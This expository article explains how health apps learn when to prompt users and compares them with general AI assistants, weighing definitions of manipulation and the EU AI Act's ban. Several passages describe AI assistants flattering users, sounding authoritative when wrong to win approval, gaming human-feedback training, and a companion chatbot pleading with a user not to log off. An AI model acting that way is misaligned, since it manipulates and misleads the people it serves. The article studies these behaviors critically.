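# Ethical norms for AI that deliberately shapes user behavior, drawn from digital health interventions

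## How health apps learn when to prompt their users

Digital health interventions are programs, usually on a phone or wearable device, that try to change people's behavior, for example by getting them to brush their teeth longer, walk more or smoke less. Some use a learning algorithm to predict when a message will help. Researchers test these systems in clinical trials, so they must decide in advance what participants agree to, which behavior the system should change, how often it may interrupt people, and who oversees it. General AI assistants (conversational systems for any task, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) also affect habits, but companies mostly build and tune them as products. Whether the trials' norms could also constrain these products depends partly on how each kind of system works.

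### The parts of a just-in-time adaptive intervention

A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is a digital program that uses current data about a person to decide whether to offer support now, and which kind. Mobile Assistance for Regulating Smoking (MARS) included a ten-day trial of app prompts for people trying to quit. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (Zhang, Dziak and colleagues, 2025) uses MARS to illustrate the standard terms for a JITAI's parts.

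MARS had six decision points a day, about two hours apart. A decision point is when the system chooses whether to send something and what to send. The action set, which health researchers usually call "intervention options", is everything the system may do at that moment. MARS could send nothing, recommend an easy coping strategy, or recommend a more demanding one, such as a mindfulness exercise. Just before each choice, the app asked whether the person was feeling a negative emotion and whether cigarettes were available. Answers like these can serve as tailoring variables, the facts about a person that a system uses to pick an action. A decision rule connects tailoring variables to actions, typically as an if-then statement such as "if stress is high, recommend a strategy; otherwise send nothing".

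The proximal outcome is the near-term, measurable behavior that a prompt is meant to change. In MARS, it was whether the person used any coping strategy in the following hour. The distal outcome is the long-term result that the proximal outcome is supposed to serve, which in MARS was seven smoke-free days in a row by week 12. The link between them is a hypothesis, since an app could get people to do breathing exercises all day without helping any of them quit smoking. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that algorithms across the field often optimize a short-term behavioral stand-in, which may or may not improve lasting health.

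### Why researchers randomize the same person hundreds of times

Suppose an app suggests a walk whenever the weather is good and its user has been sitting for an hour, and people walk more after those suggestions. The suggestions may have caused the extra walking, or the sunshine or stiff legs may have. Because the app's rule ties the prompt to conditions that make walking likely anyway, more data collected under the same rule won't separate the prompt's effect from the effects of those conditions.

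A micro-randomized trial breaks the tie by chance. At every decision point the software randomizes each participant again, to a prompt or to none. The draw takes no account of weather, mood or a crowded calendar, so prompted and unprompted moments end up, on average, with the same mix of all of these, including factors that nobody thought to measure. With a fixed probability of prompting, the effect of a prompt is then a plain difference:

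$$\text{effect} = \text{average } Y \text{ after a prompt} - \text{average } Y \text{ after no prompt}$$

where $Y$ is the proximal outcome.

*Micro-Randomized Trials*, a 2015 paper by Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, introduced the design using HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. HeartSteps could send an activity suggestion at five times of day for 42 days, which gives 210 randomizations per person. The researchers set the chance of a suggestion at 40% rather than 50%, or about two a day, because they worried that more would wear participants out. The repetition makes the estimates much more precise, since the analysis compares each person with themselves at other moments as well as with other people. The team calculated that 43 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a tenth of a standard deviation) even if people were available for only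 half of the suggestions.

HeartSteps treated people who were driving or already walking as unavailable and sent them nothing, so the trial measures the effect only at moments when a suggestion was possible. Klasnja and colleagues point out that people who find the app annoying may keep pressing "snooze", in which case later estimates mostly describe the people who still tolerate it. Comparing what happened right after each decision point would also miss delayed effects. For example, someone who ignores Monday's suggestion to walk to a salad bar may remember it and go on Tuesday.

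The design is good at tracking an effect over time. In the finished HeartSteps trial, the benefit of a suggestion shrank over the weeks. *Micro-randomised trial*, the UK government's guide to the method, describes this as possible habituation, a weakening response to a repeated prompt. The guide also warns that such a trial can't establish whether the app as a whole works. To find that out, researchers need an ordinary randomized trial, in which some people get the app and others don't. The method has spread, and Zhang and colleagues count more than 80 published studies that discuss or use it and at least 34 projects with funding from the US National Institutes of Health.

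### Letting the probability change

The review *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* describes micro-randomized trials as typically using fixed probabilities to randomize prompts. Researchers run the trial, analyze the data and write a better decision rule for the next version. Alternatively, an algorithm can revise the rule while people are still using the app. HeartSteps moved from the first approach to the second. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, by Gazi, Gao and colleagues, reports that the team used data from its first trial to design a learning algorithm for the second version, which aimed to raise step counts in the half hour after a suggestion.

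The algorithms come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. The reward is the number the algorithm is built to maximize, and it may or may not equal the proximal outcome. RL has its own names for most parts of a JITAI, and *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) translates between the two sets of terms. The table applies that translation to Oralytics, a toothbrushing app for people at risk of dental disease.

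| Part of a JITAI | Name in RL | In Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Decision time | Twice a day, in the hour before the person usually brushes |
| Action set | Actions | Send a prompt, or send nothing |
| Tailoring variables | State | Time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts, app use the day before |
| Decision rule | Policy | A probability of prompting for each state |
| Proximal outcome | Main ingredient of the reward | Seconds of good brushing |
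| Distal outcome | None | Less dental disease |

The last row matters because the algorithm targets brushing and never receives data about dental disease. The researchers assume that better brushing protects teeth.

Oralytics uses a contextual bandit, a simple form of RL that picks an action from the current context without modeling the action's later effects. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several machines has to split the coins between trying machines that might pay well and playing the one that has paid best so far. A contextual bandit makes this tradeoff separately in each kind of situation. Ignoring later effects is a weakness for an app that interrupts people, because a prompt tonight may make tomorrow's prompt less welcome. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues,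 2022) describes how the Oralytics team compensated by designing a reward that favors good brushing while limiting the burden on users. The team kept the algorithm simple because it had to run unattended on sparse, noisy data.

Thompson sampling is the method by which the algorithm splits its choices between trying things out and using what it has learned. In Oralytics, a model holds that prompting a person in state $s$ changes the expected reward by $f(s)^\top\beta$. Here $f(s)$ is a list of five numbers describing the state (the four in the table and a constant), and $\beta$ is a list of five weights. Nobody knows the right weights. So the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over them, a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which starts wide and narrows as data come in. In the textbook version, the algorithm draws one set of weights at random from this distribution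 and sends a prompt if those weights make prompting look worthwhile. The chance of a prompt therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that a prompt helps:

$$\pi(s) = P\left(f(s)^\top\beta > 0\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(s)^\top\mu}{\sqrt{f(s)^\top\Sigma f(s)}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ converts the ratio in the brackets, which is the estimated benefit divided by its uncertainty, into a probability. A ratio of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84%, and 2 gives 98%. When the data are uninformative, the uncertainty is large, so the ratio stays near zero and the algorithm prompts about half the time. It nearly always prompts when the data clearly show a benefit.

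Oralytics replaces the sharp cutoff at zero with a smooth S-shaped curve, partly so that other researchers could replicate the results. Each decision is still a random draw with a recorded probability, so the trial remains a micro-randomized trial while the algorithm learns. The analysis is harder, though, because the algorithm prompts more often in some states than in others. Analysts can't simply compare averages and have to correct for the recorded probabilities.

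### One day in the Oralytics trial

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), about five every two weeks. Each person took part for 70 days with two decision points a day, which makes 140 per person and 11,060 in all. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants, leaving 72 for analysis. The trial compares moments with and without a prompt. It has no group without the app, because everyone received the app and an electric toothbrush with sensors.

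*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the daily cycle in enough detail to follow one participant through it.

1. Early in the morning, a scheduled job fetches the list of current participants and their latest data: how long each person brushed, according to the toothbrush, and whether they opened the app.

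2. The software turns these data into a state. Recent brushing enters as a weighted average over the last 14 decision points, in which the oldest counts about 38% as much as the newest. Recent prompts enter in the same way. The other two entries are simply morning or evening, and whether the person opened the app the day before.

3. The algorithm computes the probability of prompting. The researchers had to give it starting weights, and these expected a prompt to help people who had opened the app the day before (by 53 points of reward, on a scale close to seconds of brushing) and had no view about anyone else. Take a participant on a morning early in the trial, with poor recent brushing and few recent prompts. Under the textbook formula, that person would have had a 50% chance of a prompt after a day without opening the app and about a 79% chance after a day with it. The smoothed version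 would give somewhat different figures.

4. A random draw with that probability settles whether a prompt goes out. The software does this for both of the day's decision points, and also draws up a provisional schedule for all the participant's remaining days. The phone picks up the new schedule when the participant opens the app. If the app stays closed, the phone goes by the last schedule it received.

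5. In the hour before the participant's usual brushing time, the phone shows a notification or stays silent. The algorithm has no say over the content. Its only choice is send or don't send. The messages themselves rely on reciprocity, "reciprocity by proxy" and curiosity, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024). An earlier plan for the trial, in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), gives a better idea of what that might look like on a screen: a chance to win a gift for oneself or for a favorite charity, feedback on past brushing, and facts about oral health.

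6. The next morning's job collects the new brushing data, computes the reward, and files it with the state and the action that came before it.

7. On Sunday morning the algorithm updates its distribution over the weights, using every record from every participant so far. The new distribution then governs all decisions until the following Sunday.

A single evening's brushing barely changes the model's weights, because the team assumed that rewards would vary widely around the model's predictions, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, or half the recommended two minutes. The sensors also recorded no brushing at nearly 48% of decision points. Because of this noise, the team pooled everyone's data into one model. Two participants in the same state therefore get the same probability of a prompt, whatever their individual histories of responding to prompts, so the system is only partly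 personalized. When the team later re-ran the trial in simulation, the pooled model produced an average of 69.7 seconds of brushing, and separate models for each person produced 69.4. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile. The difference is small, but it does suggest that pooling did not reduce participants' brushing.

Random draws can produce a convincing trend by luck, so the researchers simulated the trial 500 times with the benefit of prompting in a given state removed, and checked whether the real trend stood out from the simulated ones. It did in some of the 16 states they examined. Prompts helped in the evening for people who had brushed poorly (about 28 seconds on average), had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They did not help in the morning for people who were already brushing for about 100 seconds, had received prompts nearly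 half the time and had opened the app. This second result contradicted the starting weights, which had favored prompting people who opened the app. In another state, mornings after poor brushing and several prompts, the algorithm also appeared to have learned that prompts help, but the simulations produced much the same pattern without that benefit.

### How general AI assistants learn, and how they reach habits

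A developer of a general AI assistant first trains a language model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. After that, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$ such that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

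and then uses RL to push the assistant toward answers with high scores. Developers have since added other signals, including judgments by AI models and automatic checks of mathematics and code, but human preference is still the easiest place to see the contrast with Oralytics. The reward in Oralytics depends on what a person did with a toothbrush. A preference score depends on how an answer struck someone who read it, and usually nobody finds out whether the person who asked about insomnia slept any better. The timing differs as well. Most of the training happens before release, though companies can use ratings and conversations from users to train later versions.

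Assistants can still affect what people do day to day, most plainly through advice, as when someone asks for an exercise plan and follows it. The effect of tone is harder to pin down, since warm praise may keep a person going with a plan or just keep them coming back to the assistant. Some assistants also send scheduled reminders, and some start conversations unprompted. Klasnja and colleagues distinguish "pull" support, which a person has to seek out, from "push" support, which the system starts. Most use of an assistant is pull, but reminders and proactive messages are push, and they bring an assistant closest to a JITAI. Even then, an assistant has far more options than Oralytics, because it can write almost anything, while Oralytics could only send a prompt or stay silent.

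Four norms governed what Oralytics could do to its participants, and each may have a counterpart for assistants. First, people could join only if they agreed to ten weeks of data collection on their brushing at home. Second, the researchers chose the outcome and declared it before the trial began. Third, the algorithm had only two decision points a day and could always choose not to send a prompt. Fourth, the trial had oversight from UCLA's institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on people before it starts and any later change to it. The board approved the protocol and the consent procedures, and the team entered the trial in a public registry.

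## Influence, nudging and manipulation

The Oralytics researchers set out to change how long people brushed their teeth. A company that releases a general assistant may have no particular behavior in mind, but the assistant may still change how its users sleep, spend or exercise. Both are cases of influence in the broadest sense, which includes anything that changes what a person believes, feels, wants or does. The norms of digital health trials apply only to deliberate behavior-shaping. Whether an assistant does this depends on what "deliberate" means, and how worrying it is depends partly on the method.

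### From informing to coercing

Suppose someone wants a colleague to walk to work. Mentioning that the office is 20 minutes away on foot is informing, because it leaves the colleague to decide what to do with the fact. Persuading adds an argument, for example that the walk would help the colleague's bad back. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines persuasion as influencing people by offering reasons they can think about and evaluate. Coercing means narrowing people's options until the only rational one is the one the coercer wants, as when a manager threatens to fire anyone who drives.

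A nudge steers people's choices by changing the setting in which they choose, without removing options or changing what those options cost. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term, recommend nudges such as enrolling employees in a savings plan by default. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the power of defaults with organ donation, where registrations rise greatly when people have to opt out instead of opting in, because changing a default takes effort. A just-in-time prompt is also a kind of nudge, because its designers pick a moment when it is likely to work, though its message may inform or persuade.

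Paternalism is making a decision for other people, for their own good, without their agreement. The word describes a motive, so the same method can be paternalistic in one case and not in another. A school that hides the desserts to improve pupils' diets is nudging paternalistically, while a supermarket that puts candy by the till is nudging for profit. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk warns that paternalism may please people in the short run but leave them worse at making their own decisions later.

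Deception means planting a false belief. Susser et al. and Carroll et al. both treat it as a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate with the truth. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell the friend about real, recent crashes.

### What makes influence deliberate

In the most familiar sense, influence is deliberate when a designer intends it to produce a particular behavior. The makers of a phone alarm that reminds people to take a pill at eight o'clock have that intention, even though the alarm does not learn or optimize a reward.

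Influence can also be deliberate in the sense that the system's reward depends on what the user does. Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive. An incentive to change something about a person exists when a chain of causes runs from the system's action, through that change, to the reward. In Oralytics the chain is short:

$$\text{prompt} \rightarrow \text{brushing} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

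A system that maximizes the sum of its rewards over a long period has a further incentive, because its action now can change the person's later state, which then affects later rewards:

$$a_t \rightarrow s_{t+1} \rightarrow r_{t+1}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the person's state at the next step, and $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows. A single video recommendation can't get anyone addicted, but hundreds of them might. The contextual bandit in Oralytics does not plan over a series of actions. In commercial systems, this is only a partial safeguard, because a company that keeps retraining and adjusting a short-sighted algorithm may still end up selecting the versions that change users most profitably over time.

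An assistant trained on human preferences is rewarded when a rater approves of its responses. Carroll and colleagues point out that this gives it an incentive to win approval by any available means, for example by sounding authoritative when it is wrong. The raters may be contractors who never use the product. If the company also trains on users' ratings, the assistant has the same incentive to win users' approval.

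Finally, a system may have learned that influencing the user increases its reward. An incentive doesn't guarantee this, because the training may be too short, the data too limited or the system too weak to discover what works. In Oralytics, researchers could check the model's estimate of a prompt's benefit, which was clearly positive for some evenings. No one can look up a comparable estimate in a large language model.

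Oralytics was therefore deliberate in all of these senses, and few people would object to it. An assistant may shape behavior without any designer intending it, because the model learned to do so from incentives in its training. So the designer's intent is a poor test of which systems need scrutiny.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Susser and colleagues define it as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. Influence is covert if people are unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was influencing them. The vulnerabilities can be common, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or personal, such as a particular fear or a debt. People who discover that someone has manipulated them feel "played", because they acted without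 understanding their own motives.

On this account, only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label isn't, because it is in plain view and helps people decide. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because the arrangement uses a bias and works outside people's awareness. Susser and colleagues add that it may still be justified if the benefit outweighs the harm to people's autonomy. They are less convincing about open emotional pressure, which they suspect is usually a failed attempt at hidden influence. A companion chatbot that begs its user not to log off may keep the user online even though it hides very little.

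Klenk drops the requirement that manipulation be hidden. In this view, manipulators intend someone to do a particular thing and are "careless", meaning that they make no attempt to reveal good reasons for doing it. The cafeteria again counts as manipulative, and so does a mother who promises her son chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now, although she conceals nothing. The prize draws in the early plan for Oralytics would presumably count too if the app sent them on their own, since a chance to win a gift doesn't show why brushing matters. Messages with facts about oral health would not count. This is a harsh judgment of a small prize, and it suggests that Klenk's definition covers much influence that nobody needs to prevent.

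Klenk also argues that an intention to maximize a behavior necessarily displaces the intention to give reasons for it. An algorithm that maximizes walking will pick whichever message produces more steps, whether or not it gives a reason to walk. The argument is strong for the algorithm's choice but weaker for the system as a whole, because designers can limit the algorithm to messages that give reasons. The Oralytics algorithm did not control the wording of its messages, so the research team could have set this limit in advance. But an assistant composes its own messages, and nobody can review them all beforehand.

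Sax (2021), in *Optimization of What?*, puts more weight on whose interests the influence serves. Under this definition, a manipulator uses another person for self-serving ends by targeting that person's weaknesses. Manipulators usually try to hide this, but they can succeed without hiding it completely. Sax applies the definition to for-profit health apps. Whether an app earns money from subscriptions, advertising, in-app purchases or users' data, more active users mean more potential income. The companies therefore have a reason to optimize engagement, meaning how much people use or respond to the app, whether or not this benefits them.

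Sax's main example is the meditation app Headspace, which promises better health and happiness. But in a 2018 job advertisement, the company sought an analyst to find ways to increase user growth, retention and revenue. Sax relied on job advertisements because the company keeps its methods secret. The advertisements are indirect evidence, and they show what the company wanted from its data more clearly than what the app did to its users.

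Sax argues that the conditions for empowering people largely overlap with the conditions for manipulating them. Both require detailed knowledge of a person and a way to reach them when they are making a decision. For instance, a quit-smoking app could use the answers MARS collected about mood and cigarettes to offer a coping strategy at the right moment, but a tobacco company could use the same answers to time a discount. Rules that cover only data and timing would treat both uses alike, so a norm that distinguishes them must also take the goal into account.

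Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran focus on habits instead of single decisions, and argue that technologies affect autonomy by favoring some habits over others. On this view, it matters how users spend their days after months with an app, because an app could be honest in every message and still displace habits they value more. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, who has written on behavior-change technology and control, suggests also considering whether users can adjust or switch off the technology that is steering them.

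### Three hard cases

The definitions of manipulation give different results for three cases that matter for assistants. In the first, a user asks for a nightly reminder to stretch. In the second, a quit-smoking app tells users at sign-up that it will message them when they are stressed and near cigarettes, and then does so. In the third, an assistant flatters people because its training rewarded flattery, though its developers didn't intend it, as happened with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. The table applies each definition to these cases.

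| Case | Susser and colleagues | Klenk | Sax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested reminder | No | Probably not | No, if it serves the user's goal |
| Announced prompt at a weak moment | Probably not | Yes, if it makes no attempt to give reasons | Depends on whose interests it serves |
| Unintended flattery | No | Yes, if software can have intentions | No, unless the company exploits it |

Only Klenk's account poses a difficulty for the reminder, because a message that just reads "time to stretch" gives no reason to stretch. The natural reply is that the user already has reasons, and the reminder brings them back to mind. The reminder also raises little concern on the habit account, since it supports a habit the user chose, though relying on it might weaken the user's own memory for the task. The user keeps control as long as canceling is easy. The reminder becomes more doubtful when the company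 varies the wording to find out which version brings more people back into the app, because it then serves a second goal that the user never asked for.

Susser and colleagues' account gives a sensible answer for the announced prompt. The user can easily work out why the message arrived, and it helps with the craving instead of exploiting it. But suppose a betting app makes the same kind of announcement, then sends offers when its users are lonely and have just been paid. If the announcement was clear, the influence isn't covert, so it doesn't count as manipulation under their definition. Sax can object that the company is exploiting a weakness for its own gain, and Klenk can object that the offers give no reasons. Their accounts seem closer to the truth here, since knowing about a temptation often does little to weaken it.

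Flattery is the most difficult case. It can be hard to notice and plays on a very common weakness for praise, so it meets most of the conditions set by Susser and colleagues. The only one it doesn't meet is intention, which Sax also requires. Klenk's verdict depends on whether software can intend anything in the relevant sense, which Klenk assumes without fully defending. The habit account avoids this problem because it depends on how flattery affects people's habits, regardless of who wanted the flattery.

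A company can also come to intend an influence it didn't originally plan. If it discovers that its assistant flatters people, sees that usage has gone up, and changes nothing, it is now choosing that influence. Carroll and colleagues mention a still weaker requirement from the philosopher Marcia Baron, that a manipulator need only have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. A developer who trains an assistant to win approval without checking how it does so would come close to meeting that requirement from the start.

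### Looking for intention in a trained system

Another option is to look for intent in the system itself. Carroll and colleagues count a system as having intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. They stress that this doesn't imply the system has a mind, and that designers are responsible whether or not the system has intent. Intent in this sense is difficult to test for.

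One definition they discuss, by Ashton, has four conditions: the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefits from it. Oralytics arguably meets all four when it sends an evening prompt. It could have sent nothing, it receives the brushing data the next morning, its model predicts more brushing after a prompt, and more brushing earns it more reward. The third condition is hard to check for a language model that flatters users, because whatever it predicts about the user's reaction is implicit in billions of numbers that researchers can't readily interpret.

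Researchers could test behavior instead. Kenton and colleagues, whom Carroll and colleagues also discuss, define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects on the world. Applied to flattery, this might mean retraining the assistant with raters who mark down praise. If the assistant then found another way to please them, such as agreeing with their politics, that would be evidence that it was pursuing approval rather than just repeating a habit of being nice. The test is expensive, and researchers have not agreed on how much adaptation would amount to intent.

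Leaving intent out of the definition creates the opposite problem. If manipulation were any covert, harmful behavior that the system had an incentive for, the term would cover behavior that a learning algorithm might try once at random and never repeat. Carroll and colleagues think that calling this manipulation goes too far. Some researchers would go further still and treat all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. This would condemn a tutoring program that orders math exercises to help students learn faster, even though its students want it to do so.

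Harm and covertness are hard to measure. One proposal is that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it, but applying this definition requires estimating how they would have changed anyway. Micro-randomized trials can help with part of that estimate because they compare moments when users are prompted with moments when they are not. However, these trials measure behavior, and deciding whether the new behavior leaves someone better off is a value judgment. To measure covertness, researchers could ask users whether they noticed the influence, but users may misunderstand how the system works, and the question itself may lead them to answer yes.

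### The legal definition in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative systems outright, and its drafters dealt with the problem of intention by offering two routes. The ban has four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
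3. It does so "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones.

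The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* mostly do not require intent, although the word "purposefully" seems to. According to the Commission, the ban can apply to a system that manipulates people even if no human meant it to. The Commission says a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, a point for which it cites Carroll and colleagues, or may learn to game training based on human feedback. Unintended flattery could be an example of the second.

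However, the Commission doesn't regard a system as deploying a manipulative technique if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the company has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. In practice, much depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did about it. This test is more workable for a trained system than a search for intent, since investigators can examine a company's testing records.

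The harm threshold narrows the ban considerably. The Commission lists severity, cumulative effects, scale, the vulnerability of those affected, and how long the harm lasts as factors. Bruises or passing discomfort normally fall short. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into excessive exercise without rest or water. If some users could be expected to follow this advice and suffer, say, a heart attack, the ban applies whatever the provider intended. The ban doesn't cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Susser and colleagues would probably still call this chatbot manipulative if its users didn't know about the technique.

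The Commission also gives weight to consent. It says a language-learning program that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if the program is transparent and users freely agree to it. But disclosure is not always a defense, because the ban can also cover techniques that people know about and can't resist. The openly announced betting offers described above could therefore fall under the ban if the losses were serious enough. An assistant's flattery would usually fall below the threshold, but it might not if it encouraged someone to stop taking a necessary medicine. Small psychological effects are harder to classify. The Commission accepts that they can accumulate over time, and it treats emotional dependence on a companion app as a possible significant harm. It also exempts companion apps whose techniques merely make them more engaging, as long as they aren't likely to cause serious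 harm or unhealthy dependency.

The ban took effect in February 2025. The European Commission describes its guidelines on the ban as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the ban would begin on August 2, 2026, so the Commission's invented examples are probably still a better guide than decided cases.

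The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026. The changes concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, and appear to leave the manipulation clause as it was. A change in supervision matters more for general assistants. The EU's AI Office now has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fit that description.

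Other laws still apply below the threshold of significant harm. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices, and authorities need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. But consumer law concerns transactions. An assistant that flattered someone into an expensive subscription might break it, while one that gradually got the same person to stay up later talking to it might break neither consumer law nor the law that requires significant harm.

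## How much these systems change behavior

How often a health app can reasonably interrupt people depends partly on how much good the interruptions do. The best evidence comes from trials about walking, because phones and wristbands count steps automatically, so researchers don't have to rely on what people remember.

### Google's trial with Fitbit users

The largest of these trials is PEARL, which Google ran inside the Fitbit app in 2024. Lee, Hegde and colleagues published the results in November 2026 as *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*. They enrolled 13,463 American adults who said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day, and randomly assigned them to four groups for 60 days:

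- The control group got no nudges.
- The random group got one nudge a day, on a random theme and at a random time (morning or afternoon).
- The fixed group also got one a day, but the software favored themes that matched the obstacles each person had reported in a survey at the start, and the time of day they preferred.
- The RL group got one a day from a contextual bandit, which picked from 12 combinations of theme and time based on the person's age, weight, past steps and other data.

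All the nudges came from the same library of messages. Everyone, including the control group, still received Fitbit's ordinary activity reminders, so the trial measures the effect of adding nudges to those reminders. The table gives each group's average daily steps.

| Group | Month before the trial | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 |
| Random | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 |
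| Fixed | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| RL | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 |

The control group walked 390 more steps a day in month 1 without receiving a single nudge. People joined between February and June, so better weather may explain some of this, and people who sign up for a walking study may be about to walk more anyway. The researchers therefore compared the groups' gains instead of their final step counts:

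$$\text{effect} = (\text{RL after} - \text{RL before}) - (\text{control after} - \text{control before})$$

In their regression model, the RL group's advantage was 296 steps a day in month 1 and 210 in month 2, each about ten steps more than subtracting the table's figures gives. An extra 210 steps is about two minutes of walking, or 4% of what the group walked before the trial. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46 to 374 steps, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

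The paper's abstract presents the 210-step difference between RL and control as a prespecified primary analysis, but that comparison isn't among the four prespecified in the methods section: random against control, fixed against random, RL against random, and RL against fixed, all in month 2. None of those four differences was statistically significant. The RL group was ahead of the random group by 147 steps and ahead of the fixed group by 135. If the algorithm made no difference, gaps at least this large would still turn up about one time in ten. The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 200 steps, so it could easily have missed a real one of 140. In month 1 the RL group led by 218 and 238 steps, which was significant, but these were secondary results.

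Daily messages had little effect when the algorithm didn't choose them. In month 2, the random and fixed groups walked 63 and 75 more steps than the control group, differences that could easily be due to chance. Tailoring messages to survey answers worked no better than picking them at random, perhaps because obstacles change from day to day. Some messages also assumed that people had sidewalks or stairs nearby when they didn't.

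The paper is unclear about how often the RL group received what the algorithm recommended. Its formula implies that the software followed the recommendation only 20–30% of the time and otherwise chose at random, but another sentence in the same paragraph implies 70–80%. The RL group's messages differed only modestly from the random group's, with 10% more about people's ability to be active and 7% more in the later time slot. If the lower figure is right, the trial may understate what a more thoroughly personalized system could do.

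### Who dropped out of the analysis

The step counts above come from 7,711 of the 13,463 people enrolled. The paper reports this as 68.0%, but it is 57%. Of the others, 1,522 formally withdrew and 1,511 had too little data, meaning fewer than seven days with at least 500 steps in one of the months. Most of the remaining 2,700 or so presumably failed the eligibility check, since people reported their own step counts when they joined and the researchers later checked them against Fitbit's records.

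The analysis kept 55% of the control group and 59% of both the RL and fixed groups. The difference could distort the comparison between the control and RL groups if, say, the control participants who stayed were unusually keen walkers. The comparison between the fixed and RL groups is somewhat more reliable because the analysis kept the same share of each. Lee and colleagues found that the data weren't missing at random.

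They also interpret the drop from 296 steps to 210 as a weakening of the effect. That may be right, but their model of day-by-day steps supports it only weakly. In that model, the RL group's advantage shrank by 0.6 steps a day, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

### A larger effect in a smaller trial

The DIAMANTE trial tested daily text messages on people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. For one group, a learning algorithm used Thompson sampling to choose the type of message and the time of day. A second group got random messages, and a control group got only a weekly question about mood. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, report that the first group increased their daily steps, counted by their own phones, by 19% over 24 weeks.

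The 19% comes from fitting a straight line to each group's daily steps. The adaptive group's line rises by 3.6 steps a day, or 606 steps over 168 days.

| Group | Daily steps at start (model) | Gain over 24 weeks | Daily steps at end (model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 |
| Random | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 |
| Control | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 |

The adaptive group started lowest, so by the end it was only 46 steps ahead of the random group and 187 ahead of the control group. The differences at the start weren't statistically significant in the model, but on the first day the adaptive group averaged 2,277 steps, against 3,471 and 3,701 in the other two. A group that starts unusually low by chance tends to rise afterward regardless of the intervention (regression to the mean), which may account for some of the 19%.

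The algorithm also sent more messages. On any day it could send a message about the person's step count, a motivational message, both or neither. It skipped the step-count message 6% of the time and the motivational message 9% of the time, compared with 20% and 24% in the random group, so the adaptive group got about 18% more messages. DIAMANTE's results therefore don't separate the benefit of better-chosen messages from the benefit of more of them, whereas in PEARL all three nudged groups got one message a day.

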